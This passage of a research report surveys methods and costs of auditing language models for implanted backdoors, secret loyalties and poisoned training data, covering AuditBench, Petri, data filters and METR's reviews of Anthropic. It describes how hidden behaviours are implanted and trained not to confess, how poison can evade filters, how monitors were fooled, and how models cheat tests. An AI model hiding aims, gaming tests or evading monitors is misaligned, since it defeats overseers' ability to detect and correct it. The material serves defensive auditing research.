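Winning the game depended on training-data search and interpretability. A developer has both, but someone who downloads a published model usually has no training data to search. The result may also overstate the investigator's ability, because the researchers developed and scored it on the same game.

The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and 88% of its runs produced a test that could distinguish altered models from unaltered ones. The third holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

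Anthropic released an open-source tool of this last kind, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An "auditor" model then plays the users and tools in a long conversation with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. Anthropic says that testing an idea with Petri takes only minutes of hands-on work. Petri brought out deception, attempts to subvert oversight and cooperation with misuse in its first published use, which covered 111 instructions and 14 leading models.

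Models may behave better than usual when they recognise a test, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the conversations more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios. Petri still explores only situations that somebody has described, and a person has to interpret its findings.

### Fifty-six altered models

One test model can't show whether an auditing method works in general. *AuditBench* provides 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, that cover 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to notice, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

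The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. *Demonstration training* used 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. *Document training* used 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in the model. They then trained every model not to confess, either by rewarding discreet answers alone or by penalising confessions as well. This produced four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of methods.

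The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025. It could write up to 25,000 tokens, not counting what its tools returned, and then had to name ten behaviours that the model under investigation might have. A run succeeded if another model, which was given the true behaviour, judged that any of the ten matched it. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

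| Tools the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and automated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |

*Honesty steering* shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. *Prefilling* means writing the first words of the model's answer, and *text completion* means having the model continue raw text outside a conversation. In the automated versions, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 prompts at a time and returned all the results. When the investigator had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

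On document-trained models, automated text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. The overall average of 58.0% therefore implies a rate of only about 31% on demonstration-trained models. Text completion probably works so well on document-trained models because they had learned to continue documents about their own behaviour, but an attacker does not need to put a description of the plan in the training data.

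The hardest models were trained on demonstrations and also penalized for confessing. The investigator succeeded on them 22.2% of the time across all the sets of tools. Nine of the 12 added tools made it do worse than chat alone, and the best raised its success rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

Access to the model's internals helped in some cases. For example, the investigator found a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with features from a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with *activation oracles*, which are models that describe another model's internal activity in words. But automated prompting, which doesn't require access to internals, found it in 15. Over the whole benchmark, the best tools needed only the ability to send the model text in any format.

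The AuditBench investigator could not search the training data, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's finding that searching training data was a key to winning its game.

### Why good evidence can be wasted

A tool can produce strong evidence of a hidden behaviour without making the investigator any more successful. *AuditBench* calls this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

This is partly because the investigator often ignored its tools. It never used ordinary text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would have written anyway.

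Other tools misled the investigator. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped with some behaviours. With them, 41 of 64 runs found a tendency to defer to mistaken users, up from 17. But only 37 found a concern for animal welfare, down from 60. Honesty steering hurt results more, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

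The investigator could find relevant evidence and still miss its significance. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which were a clue to the cheating, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

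Checking a theory is much easier than thinking of the right one. A more capable investigator might do better at both, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, but even a better investigator can't get evidence from a model that reveals none.

### What one investigation costs

The benchmark's settings allow a rough comparison of the two bills. Suppose the investigator uses an automated tool ten times, with 100 prompts each time. The tool limits each answer to 128 tokens, and the prompts might take about as many tokens to write:

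25,000 + (10 × 100 × 128) + (10 × 100 × 128) = 281,000 tokens

At $10 per million, this comes to $2.81. The investigator also has to reread its notes and results at every step, which could double the bill, so one investigation costs about $5 and 16 cost about $80.

Implanting a behaviour costs more. Demonstration training needs 12 million tokens, or $120, if each of the 6,000 conversations takes 2,000 tokens to plan and write. Document training needs 20 million tokens, or $200, if each document is 500 tokens long. The examples for concealment training might double these figures. Training probably takes several hours on one data-centre chip, or about $20 at $3 an hour. With the doubling, the total is roughly $250 to $450.

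By this estimate, a single investigation costs less than a fiftieth as much as implanting the behaviour it looks for. That counts against a simple version of the claim that corruption is cheaper than checking. But the investigation has only a 58% chance of including the correct behaviour in its list of ten guesses. Running the investigator again helps most with behaviours that it already finds fairly often. Of the attacker's two methods, demonstration training is cheaper and makes the behaviour harder to find.

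A subtle preference can also cost far less to implant. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-weight model a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta by training it on about 2,300 short exercises in continuing number sequences. The model learned to match the output probabilities of a copy instructed to favour Fanta, so the training text never mentioned the brand. The exercises contained at most 300,000 tokens, which would cost about $3.

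### Auditing for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested how much an auditor has to know to find a model's hidden loyalty. They used models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. In conversations unlike those used in training, each model encouraged extreme acts about 70% of the time when the user had extreme views and the conversation involved the politician the model was loyal to. The models did so in at most 2.5% of conversations when the user did not have extreme views, and in at most 1% when the conversation involved a different politician.

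The researchers then questioned the models in five ways, including direct interrogation, prefilling and having the model write the user's messages. They varied the amount of inside knowledge used and collected 30 answers for each combination of method, model and level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
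| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician's name | 17% |

Petri did little better. Its scores for the two larger models were close to those for the original versions until the auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances. The researchers also trained three models on data in which only 3% to 12.5% of the examples were poisoned. The models' loyalties still worked in 56% to 65% of matching conversations, but no method exposed them in more than one answer out of 30, even when the auditor knew the politician's name.

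Detection may have been poor partly because the implanted behaviour was narrow. Even with full knowledge of the behaviour, Petri brought out the loyalty in only 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models, and almost never in the models trained on diluted poison. An attacker with better training data might produce a loyalty that appears more reliably, which would be more useful to the attacker but also easier to catch.

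An auditor could check every plausible politician in every plausible set of circumstances. With 1,000 names, 100 sets of circumstances and 20 Petri conversations for each combination, that takes 2 million conversations. If each uses 30,000 tokens, the search costs $600,000, a thousand times as much as writing the training examples. A sensible auditor would start with the most powerful people and run far fewer conversations. The search would also be easier if the attacker were careless. One model trained without counter-examples supported extreme acts for other politicians in up to 19 of 100 conversations, so an auditor could have found a lead even while testing the wrong name.

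### Making a hidden aim easier to see

Some newer methods change the model first, so that a hidden aim shows up in ordinary testing. Talaei and colleagues used one on models with a hidden preference for Fanta or owls. These models named their favourite when asked about soft drinks or animals and behaved normally on other subjects. Before the models were changed, Petri, which the researchers had told to look for preferences, identified the preference in 33% of sessions for Fanta and 37% for owls. The AuditBench investigator identified it in 17% and 13%.

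The method starts from the original model and attaches a small add-on, which is trained to make the original imitate the suspect model on 5,000 ordinary prompts. The add-on is too small to copy everything that changed, so it mostly learns the strongest consistent difference. If that difference is a preference, the imitation shows it more openly than the suspect model does. Petri then found the preference for Fanta in every session and the preference for owls in 70%. The investigator's rates rose to 67% for Fanta and 30% for owls.

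The auditor needs the original model and the suspect model's output probabilities, but doesn't have to guess the subject of the preference. A company that paid someone else to fine-tune a known model might have both. But the method may work less well against other attacks. The researchers implanted the preferences by training the model to imitate a copy of itself that was given extra instructions, and their add-on works much as such instructions do. They warn that poisoned data or a backdoor may leave a more scattered difference that the add-on can't capture.

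Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, instead measure how easily a model learns the behaviour that the auditor suspects. The auditor fine-tunes it on a few hundred obvious examples while allowing only a small share *p* of the trainable weights to change. The score compares the result with ordinary fine-tuning:

*R* = strength of the behaviour with share *p* trainable ÷ strength with all trainable

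A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need fewer changes to show it everywhere, so its *R* should be higher than that of a similar model without the behaviour. The comparison was usually useful when between 3% and 25% of the weights could change. If too few can change, neither model learns anything, and if all of them can, both models learn the behaviour equally well.

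The method separated five specially made test models from control models trained without the hidden behaviour, which ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to do. It also worked on seven models from AuditBench, and on a behaviour nobody had planted: an open Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. With 5% of the weights trainable, the Qwen model scored 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in it.

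An auditor using this method has to suspect the right behaviour but doesn't need to know when it appears. To find a secret loyalty, the auditor would still have to guess whom the model is loyal to, but not the circumstances in which it acts on that loyalty. Each suspicion requires several short training runs and a suitable comparison, so the cost of the audit still grows with the number of behaviours to check. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

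They chose their seven models from the smaller ones in AuditBench, which have 14 billion weights, by how clearly each showed the behaviour it was supposed to have. If some of the larger models show theirs only faintly, investigators may sometimes fail on AuditBench because there is little to find.

### What a clean verdict is worth

The AuditBench investigator has to name ten behaviours at the end of every run, so it can't report that a model has no hidden behaviour and would name ten even for an unaltered model. The 58% is how often its list includes the actual hidden behaviour, which the researchers already know. An auditor of an unknown model would get ten theories and have to test each one.

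Suppose somebody turned the investigator into a test that finds 58% of hidden aims and never raises a false alarm. If *π* is the chance of a hidden aim before the audit and *r* is the recall, the chance that remains after a clean result is:

*π*(1 − *r*) / [*π*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *π*)]

An auditor who initially put the chance of a hidden aim at 10% would still put it at 4.5%. With the 22.2% recall from the hardest models, the estimate would fall only to 8%. Both figures assume that a real hidden aim would be about as easy to find as the 14 the researchers chose, and nobody knows whether that is true.

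False alarms make the verdict harder to interpret, and there is little evidence on how common they are. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and used two harmless versions for comparison. Petri generated about 2,100 conversations, as it would before a real release. A researcher who did not know which models were which then classified all five correctly from the results within two hours.

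Two harmless models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. An auditor who wrongly accused 78% of harmless models would still clear both 5% of the time. The auditor also found warning signs in the harmless models, including a false and misleading report by one of them, but put the chance that either was a saboteur below 50%. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the test provides little evidence about models that conceal their aims.

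Lamerton and Roger found a clearer problem with false alarms. When Petri's auditor was told exactly which loyalty to look for, the smallest altered model seemed loyal in 8 of 20 conversations, but its original version seemed loyal in 14 of 20. The small model apparently went along with extreme requests whether or not anyone had trained it to. In the tests without Petri, an automatic judge flagged 106 answers as evidence of the loyalty, but the researchers confirmed only 71 when they read them.

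Repeating an audit doesn't solve this if the auditor counts a single report of a hidden aim as a detection. Suppose each session with a clean model has a 5% chance of reporting an aim that isn't there. Over 30 sessions, the chance of at least one false report is 79%. For this reason, Talaei and colleagues reported the share of sessions that found the preference. An auditor who doesn't know the answer could check whether the same theory recurs across sessions, and compare the results with those from a model known to be clean.

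Audits sometimes flag real problems that nobody planted. *AuditBench* scanned 11,060 transcripts from its first round of investigations and found that some models were inventing replies from the user. It traced this to a fault in the data for one kind of concealment training, where an average of 11.2% of the examples ended with a user's message instead of the assistant's. It then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The other unplanned behaviours that the scan flagged appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 further samples, so most were probably chance outputs.

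An automated audit can also miss evidence that it has already collected. In the sabotage test, Petri's overall summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts from the other two contained clear sabotage, and even stated intentions to commit it, but combining thousands of results obscured this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

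## Checking the training data and the training record

An auditor who has only the finished model must guess what it might do and what might trigger that behavior. An auditor who also has the training data can search it for the corruption itself, which is a large but finite task. A large training set might hold 10 billion documents, while there are over 10,000 times as many possible three-token triggers. One search also covers every model trained on the same data.

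### Hashes and delayed snapshots

The least demanding check takes almost no computing. It compares each downloaded file with the hash that the maintainer recorded. Several image datasets adopted it to guard against attackers who buy expired domains.

The main drawback of the check is that it throws away good data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images with a fresh download from 2023. About 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images. A "perceptual" hash tolerates small changes and would keep more of the images, but an attacker can design a picture to match it.

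A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer recorded the hash, so a document that was already poisoned by then will still match. Hashes therefore offer little protection against poisoned text from Common Crawl, which has no earlier, trusted version to compare with.

For Wikipedia, where a malicious edit has to survive only until the next snapshot, Carlini and colleagues suggested changing the timing. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker couldn't predict when each one was due. Volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to notice vandalism, so this would protect roughly 90% of articles:

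1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. The researchers estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Attackers could still target quiet articles and languages with few moderators, or write edits that look correct to a human reader.

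### Choosing sources

A developer can also leave out text from sources it doesn't trust. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. A developer can't take this very far while nearly all of its text comes from the open web, but narrow exclusions may remove little text. Graf and colleagues detected comments on only 3.4% of crawled pages. Dropping all those pages, or just cutting out the comments, would mostly close off comments as a route into the training data.

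Blocklists work when the attacker uses a known address. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that activists have built to disrupt AI crawlers. They found 564 documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses that users had disclosed on Reddit, and one page from such a tool in FineWeb, a published training set. Those three addresses are easy to block, but one of the tools, Poison Fountain, lets other website owners forward crawlers' requests to it, so its output can appear under any of their domains.

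### What filters catch

Developers already filter web text for quality, but these filters are poor at detecting poison. Poison Fountain is a service that produces normal-looking text and code containing deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses, and three trained annotators found errors in 66.5% of a sample of the code. A public pipeline for cleaning code rejected only 6.4% of the service's code, compared with 5.0% of real files from GitHub, which is hardly better than deleting files at random.

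The researchers conclude that such pipelines check a document's format but not whether its content is correct. They also tested *tarpits*, tools that trap crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. A trivial change to punctuation raised the share of tarpit text that survived cleaning from 16.4% to 91.9%.

Filters built to remove poisoned training data vary widely in how much they catch. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal data, such as pictures with captions, that caught an average of 98.4% of the poison in 19 test datasets. The filter also wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean examples on average, and 16.2% in the worst case. Three rival filters caught between 7% and 47% of the poison in the same data.

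*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports much worse results for text. The poisoned examples were designed to make a model leak private data, but they resembled ordinary question-and-answer pairs from the same field. The researchers tried three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge. The best configuration caught 40% of the poisoned examples, and many caught none.

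The best evidence on what filtering costs at the scale of pretraining comes from work with a different purpose. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology from the 550 billion tokens used to train models with 6.9 billion weights. A simple program first searched every document for words from a blocklist. It passed about 8% of the pretraining documents to a small language model, which decided whether each one was really about the unwanted subject. This second stage took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The whole run lasted about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which at the earlier price of $3 per chip-hour comes to:

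80 × 36 × $3 = $8,640

At the same rate, filtering 10 trillion tokens would cost about $160,000. A poison filter may not have a blocklist, because nobody knows which words to look for. The small model would then have to read everything, which could cost up to 12 times as much, or $1.9 million. The true figure is probably lower, because long documents are more likely to contain listed words, so the model may already have read much more than 8% of the text.

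The cost of filtering grows with the amount of text, while the cost of training grows with both the amount of text and the number of weights. If a model with ten times as many weights used the same filtered text, filtering could therefore be a tenth as large relative to the training cost. An attacker's cost of placing 250 documents doesn't rise with the amount of text or the number of weights.

A filter for a known subject can still miss many documents. *DETER* (2026) tested a classifier meant to keep medical text out of pretraining. Medical text is easier to define than poisoned text, but at the setting that best balanced missed documents against false alarms, the classifier would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training set.

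### 250 documents among 10 billion

The rarity of poison makes false alarms a serious problem for anyone who wants to inspect what a filter flags. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 250 documents in a training set of 10 billion are bad, and that a filter has 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

bad documents flagged = 250 × 0.99 ≈ 248

good documents flagged = 10,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 10 million

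Only about one flagged document in 40,000 would be bad. Reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would take 167,000 hours, or about 83 working years, and cost $5 million at $30 an hour. A large developer could afford that, but reviewers would probably miss many of the bad documents that look normal, because bad ones would be so rare. Reading the entire training set would cost about $5 billion. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, reasonably calls full screening by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive.

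Language models could read the documents more cheaply, but they aren't yet a good substitute for human annotators. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions that human annotators had followed to label Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the annotators.

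However, the developer can discard every flagged document without working out which ones are bad, and lose only 0.1% of its training set. O'Brien and colleagues discarded over 8% of their pretraining documents in their strictest filtering and saw no loss of unrelated abilities, though they repeated a little of the remaining text to make up the difference. But false alarms may cluster in one kind of document, such as software installation guides, and a model could then miss much of what it would have learned about that subject.

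Developers can discard a suspicious document without investigating it, so a false alarm about training data loses them only one document. False alarms are a much bigger problem when auditing a finished model, because nobody wants to discard a model on suspicion alone and each alarm starts an expensive investigation.

Discarding flagged documents also raises the attacker's bill. If the filter has recall *r*, only a share 1 − *r* of the poison gets through, so an attacker who needs *n* documents in the training set has to supply:

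*n* / (1 − *r*)

With 99% recall, the attacker needs 100 times as many documents. The table applies several measured recall rates to the comment campaign, estimated earlier at $63 for getting 250 gibberish documents past ordinary quality filters. The rates come from different kinds of data, so the table shows only how strongly the attacker's cost depends on recall.

| Filter | Recall | Documents the attacker must supply | Cost of posting |
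|---|---|---|---|
| No extra filter | 0% | 250 | $63 |
| Code-cleaning pipeline (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) | 6.4% | 267 | $67 |
| Best text filter in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* | 40% | 417 | $105 |
| Medical classifier (*DETER*) | 85% | 1,667 | $420 |
| Multimodal filter (*TraceGuard*) | 98.4% | 15,625 | $3,900 |
| Illustrative filter | 99% | 25,000 | $6,300 |

Raising the filter's recall from 85% to 99% helps far more than raising it from zero to 85%. Even so, $6,300 is much less than the developer would spend on filtering. The filter is better value than this comparison suggests, because one pass works against every attacker and the developer doesn't have to guess the trigger. It also helps more against larger attacks. At 99% recall, hijacking an agent with 500,000 documents would require about 1.3 billion comments, but only about 15 million pages in a monthly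 crawl seem to accept comments from strangers.

### Poison written as ordinary prose

The multiplier of 100 assumes that every poisoned document has the same 1% chance of getting through. Real filters catch some styles of writing much more often than others. Suppose a filter catches every poisoned document except those in one style, which make up 1% of the poison in the developer's test. Its measured recall is 99%, but an attacker who writes only in that style needs no extra documents. Attackers can look for such a style by running published filters on their own drafts.

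This is the main objection to relying on filters, and Hu and colleagues raise a version of it about their own attack. Their most effective poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, instead of imitating a conversation with an agent. They argue that this leaves little for a filter to recognise, and that filters would have to catch nearly all the poisoned documents because an attacker needs so few.

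They didn't test a filter, though, and their figures suggest that an imperfect one could help a great deal. Removing 99% of about 500,000 poisoned documents would leave about 5,000. In their largest model, the rare-string attack had nearly disappeared at 50,000. Good prose also couldn't hide the web address that every poisoned document had to contain. A developer could look for unfamiliar addresses that appear in thousands of unrelated documents. This search would raise false alarms, because download addresses for popular software also appear in many documents, but the developer could check the flagged addresses or discard the documents that contain them.

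An attack that needs only a few hundred documents, or one whose documents share no fixed text, would be much harder to find this way. For fluent poisoned text of that kind, the low recall rates on fine-tuning data are a better guide.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

Once someone notices a model misbehaving, its training data can help explain why. *Data attribution* means estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The most direct method is to retrain the model without that example and compare the results. For Hu and colleagues' largest model, which took four and a half days to pretrain on 16 chips, each comparison would cost about $5,200.

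Faster methods use gradients to identify documents that may have contributed to the bad behaviour. They flag a document if training on it would change the weights in a way that makes the behaviour more likely. But computing the gradient for one document takes about as much work as training on it once, so scoring every document this way would take roughly as much computation as the original pretraining. An auditor can avoid most of that work by first narrowing the list with an ordinary text search.

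Removing one document at a time is also a poor way to find poisoned documents. If an attacker planted 250 documents and 200 would have been enough, the backdoor would survive the loss of any one of them, so each would seem to have had almost no effect. An auditor has to test similar documents as a group, and must first work out which ones belong together.

A simple search can be enough to find poisoned data that contains the behaviour. If an agent contacts a strange web address, an auditor can search the training data for that address, and the matching documents may lead to the rest of the poisoned data. AuditBench traced its models' invented user replies to faulty training examples in a similar way. Search fails when the data doesn't mention the behaviour, as with the number sequences that gave a model a hidden preference for Fanta.

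Attribution starts from an observed behaviour, so it can't replace the search for an unknown trigger. It is more useful once investigators have a lead. Anthropic's auditing agents relied on access to the training data to win their auditing game.

### Proofs of training data

All these checks assume that the data on file is the data that produced the model. An outside auditor has to take the developer's word for this. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) reported that developers typically made general, unverifiable claims about their training data, especially for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

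*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that a developer give a trusted verifier a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the code and settings, and versions of the model saved during training. The verifier could check the transcript by repeating the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

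Their cheaper test relies on the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. They measure this with the *loss*, which is high when a model predicts a text badly:

memorisation of a document = average loss on unseen text − loss on the document

In an accurate transcript, the model's memorisation of each portion of the data jumps in the next saved version and then slowly fades. A developer who invents a saved version, or skips much of the declared data, disturbs this pattern. Sampling 1% of each portion is enough to detect the pattern. The tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any portions the verifier decides to retrain.

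A dishonest developer might instead construct a false dataset that would produce the same weights. To prevent this, the protocol uses a hash of the whole dataset to set the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character of the data then changes both completely. This should also obstruct the undetectable backdoor that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues planted by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, because the trainer could no longer choose those numbers freely.

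In experiments on GPT-2 Small, Choi and colleagues detected transcripts stitched together from two training runs and transcripts with invented intermediate versions of the model. Undeclared extra data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't measure memorisation of text it has never seen. The researchers added 5% computer code to one of the 18 portions of the data. The weights changed more than usual during that portion, and retraining on it confirmed that something was wrong.

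Each portion contained about 490 million tokens, so the 5% came to roughly 25 million. The 250 documents that made models produce gibberish contained 420,000 tokens, about a sixtieth of that. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors. They also think a check that uses far less compute than full retraining will almost inevitably miss a difference of a few documents.

The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model generates its training data as it trains, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance. The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's data, code and weights, which are usually trade secrets.

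Even a perfect proof would show only that the declared data produced the model. Poison that an outsider placed on the web would be part of the declared data, so the proof would not detect it. The proof would still assure a regulator that the dataset the regulator had filtered and searched was the one used to train the model.

### When the record is false or missing

An insider can defeat many of these checks by altering what the checkers compare against. Carlini and colleagues say that their defences assume honest maintainers. Someone who adds documents before the hashes are computed will get valid hashes for them, and someone who controls the list of hashes can replace it later. The researchers suggest public records of each dataset, similar to the public logs of website security certificates, so that outsiders could notice later changes. Such a log would not reveal that a document was already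 bad when it was added.

An insider can also leave the data alone and change the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning, or edit the weights after training. Choi and colleagues warn that their tests can miss small changes to the weights, and Microsoft's Lazarus backdoor requires only a very small change. A hash of the final weights, recorded as soon as training ends, would reveal a later edit if the insider couldn't alter the hash too.

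A company that downloads a model without its training data has nothing to filter or search. Even if the publisher supplies a dataset, the company can't be sure that the model was trained on it and nothing else. It can still check the model's answers as they come out. Alber and colleagues built a screen that compares medical models' answers with a structured database of medical knowledge. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the screen caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and about one in five of the answers it flagged was a false alarm. The proportion of false alarms would rise if harmful answers were rarer in ordinary use than in the test.

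A company can check a model's answers against a trusted store of facts without having the training data or knowing the trigger, but it has to check every answer for as long as it uses the model. Medicine has such a store, but no database lists every command that a coding agent might properly run.

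## What audits of real models cost and who can afford them

When researchers plant a behaviour in a test model, they can check whether an auditor has found it. Nobody can check an audit of a commercial model this way, so the result is a judgement. How far to trust that judgement depends on the staff time, computing and access that went into the audit. Developers and outside evaluators sometimes publish these inputs, but they rarely publish what the audit cost.

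### What goes into an assessment

METR, a non-profit, evaluates some leading AI models before release. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a set it described as minimal. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked unpaid and had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Both checks measured what the models could do, and METR didn't design either to find hidden aims.

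The computing for an automated alignment test is cheap. If each of the roughly 2,100 Petri conversations in the sabotage test by Treutlein and colleagues took 30,000 tokens, at $10 per million:

2,100 × 30,000 = 63 million tokens

63 × $10 = $630

A researcher needed no more than two hours to read the results, but those saboteurs weren't hiding their aims. An audit for concealed aims would need more computing and more reading.

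Monitoring a model in use takes staff time every week. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's report of the same name, says that about 50 flagged runs a week reach human reviewers. If each review takes an hour, that is a little more than one full-time job. The count alone doesn't show whether the number is small because the automatic filters are accurate or because they miss a lot.

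METR's largest assessment so far looked at whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study AI agents that they used internally over one month. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this included access to the companies' most capable internal models. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

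In that assessment, METR examined whether agents could start running somewhere without permission and concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale. METR was not searching for planted behaviour, but a backdoored agent would have to get past the same monitors, so the weeks of tests on those monitors provide useful evidence about both dangers.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside assessments up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators could only query the models. A small but growing number of projects with government institutes had tested deeper access, for example to models' written reasoning and to internal documents.

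### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests.

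Anthropic judges that each of these four lines of evidence, on its own, makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. A model that recognises tests could undermine two of them, because much of the experience with earlier models also comes from testing. That experience is also a poor guide to poisoning, since a clean record for earlier models doesn't show that nobody corrupted the data for the latest one.

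Anthropic's report separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and rates the expected harm from it as low. One limitation it lists is that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The report also claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. This is the claim most closely related to backdoors and secret loyalties, and Anthropic argues for it in less than a page.

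Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples found only in the report's internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

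A model's limited capabilities are more reassuring about accidental misalignment than about sabotage. A model that develops a harmful aim by itself also has to devise a plan and keep it secret, whereas a backdoored model only has to carry out a command, because the attacker has already done the planning. The agents in SilentCall could steal credentials this way with 4 billion weights.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

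METR had reached similar verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and expressed doubt about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but did not think the company's report adequately supported that conclusion. An outside reviewer that repeatedly accepts a conclusion without accepting the argument for it is presumably relying on its own background knowledge of what the models can do, and that knowledge will be less reassuring as the models improve.

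### Access and independence

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". The company said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

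EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. At an assumed $300,000 a year per person for salary and overheads, the team would cost $1.8 million a year.

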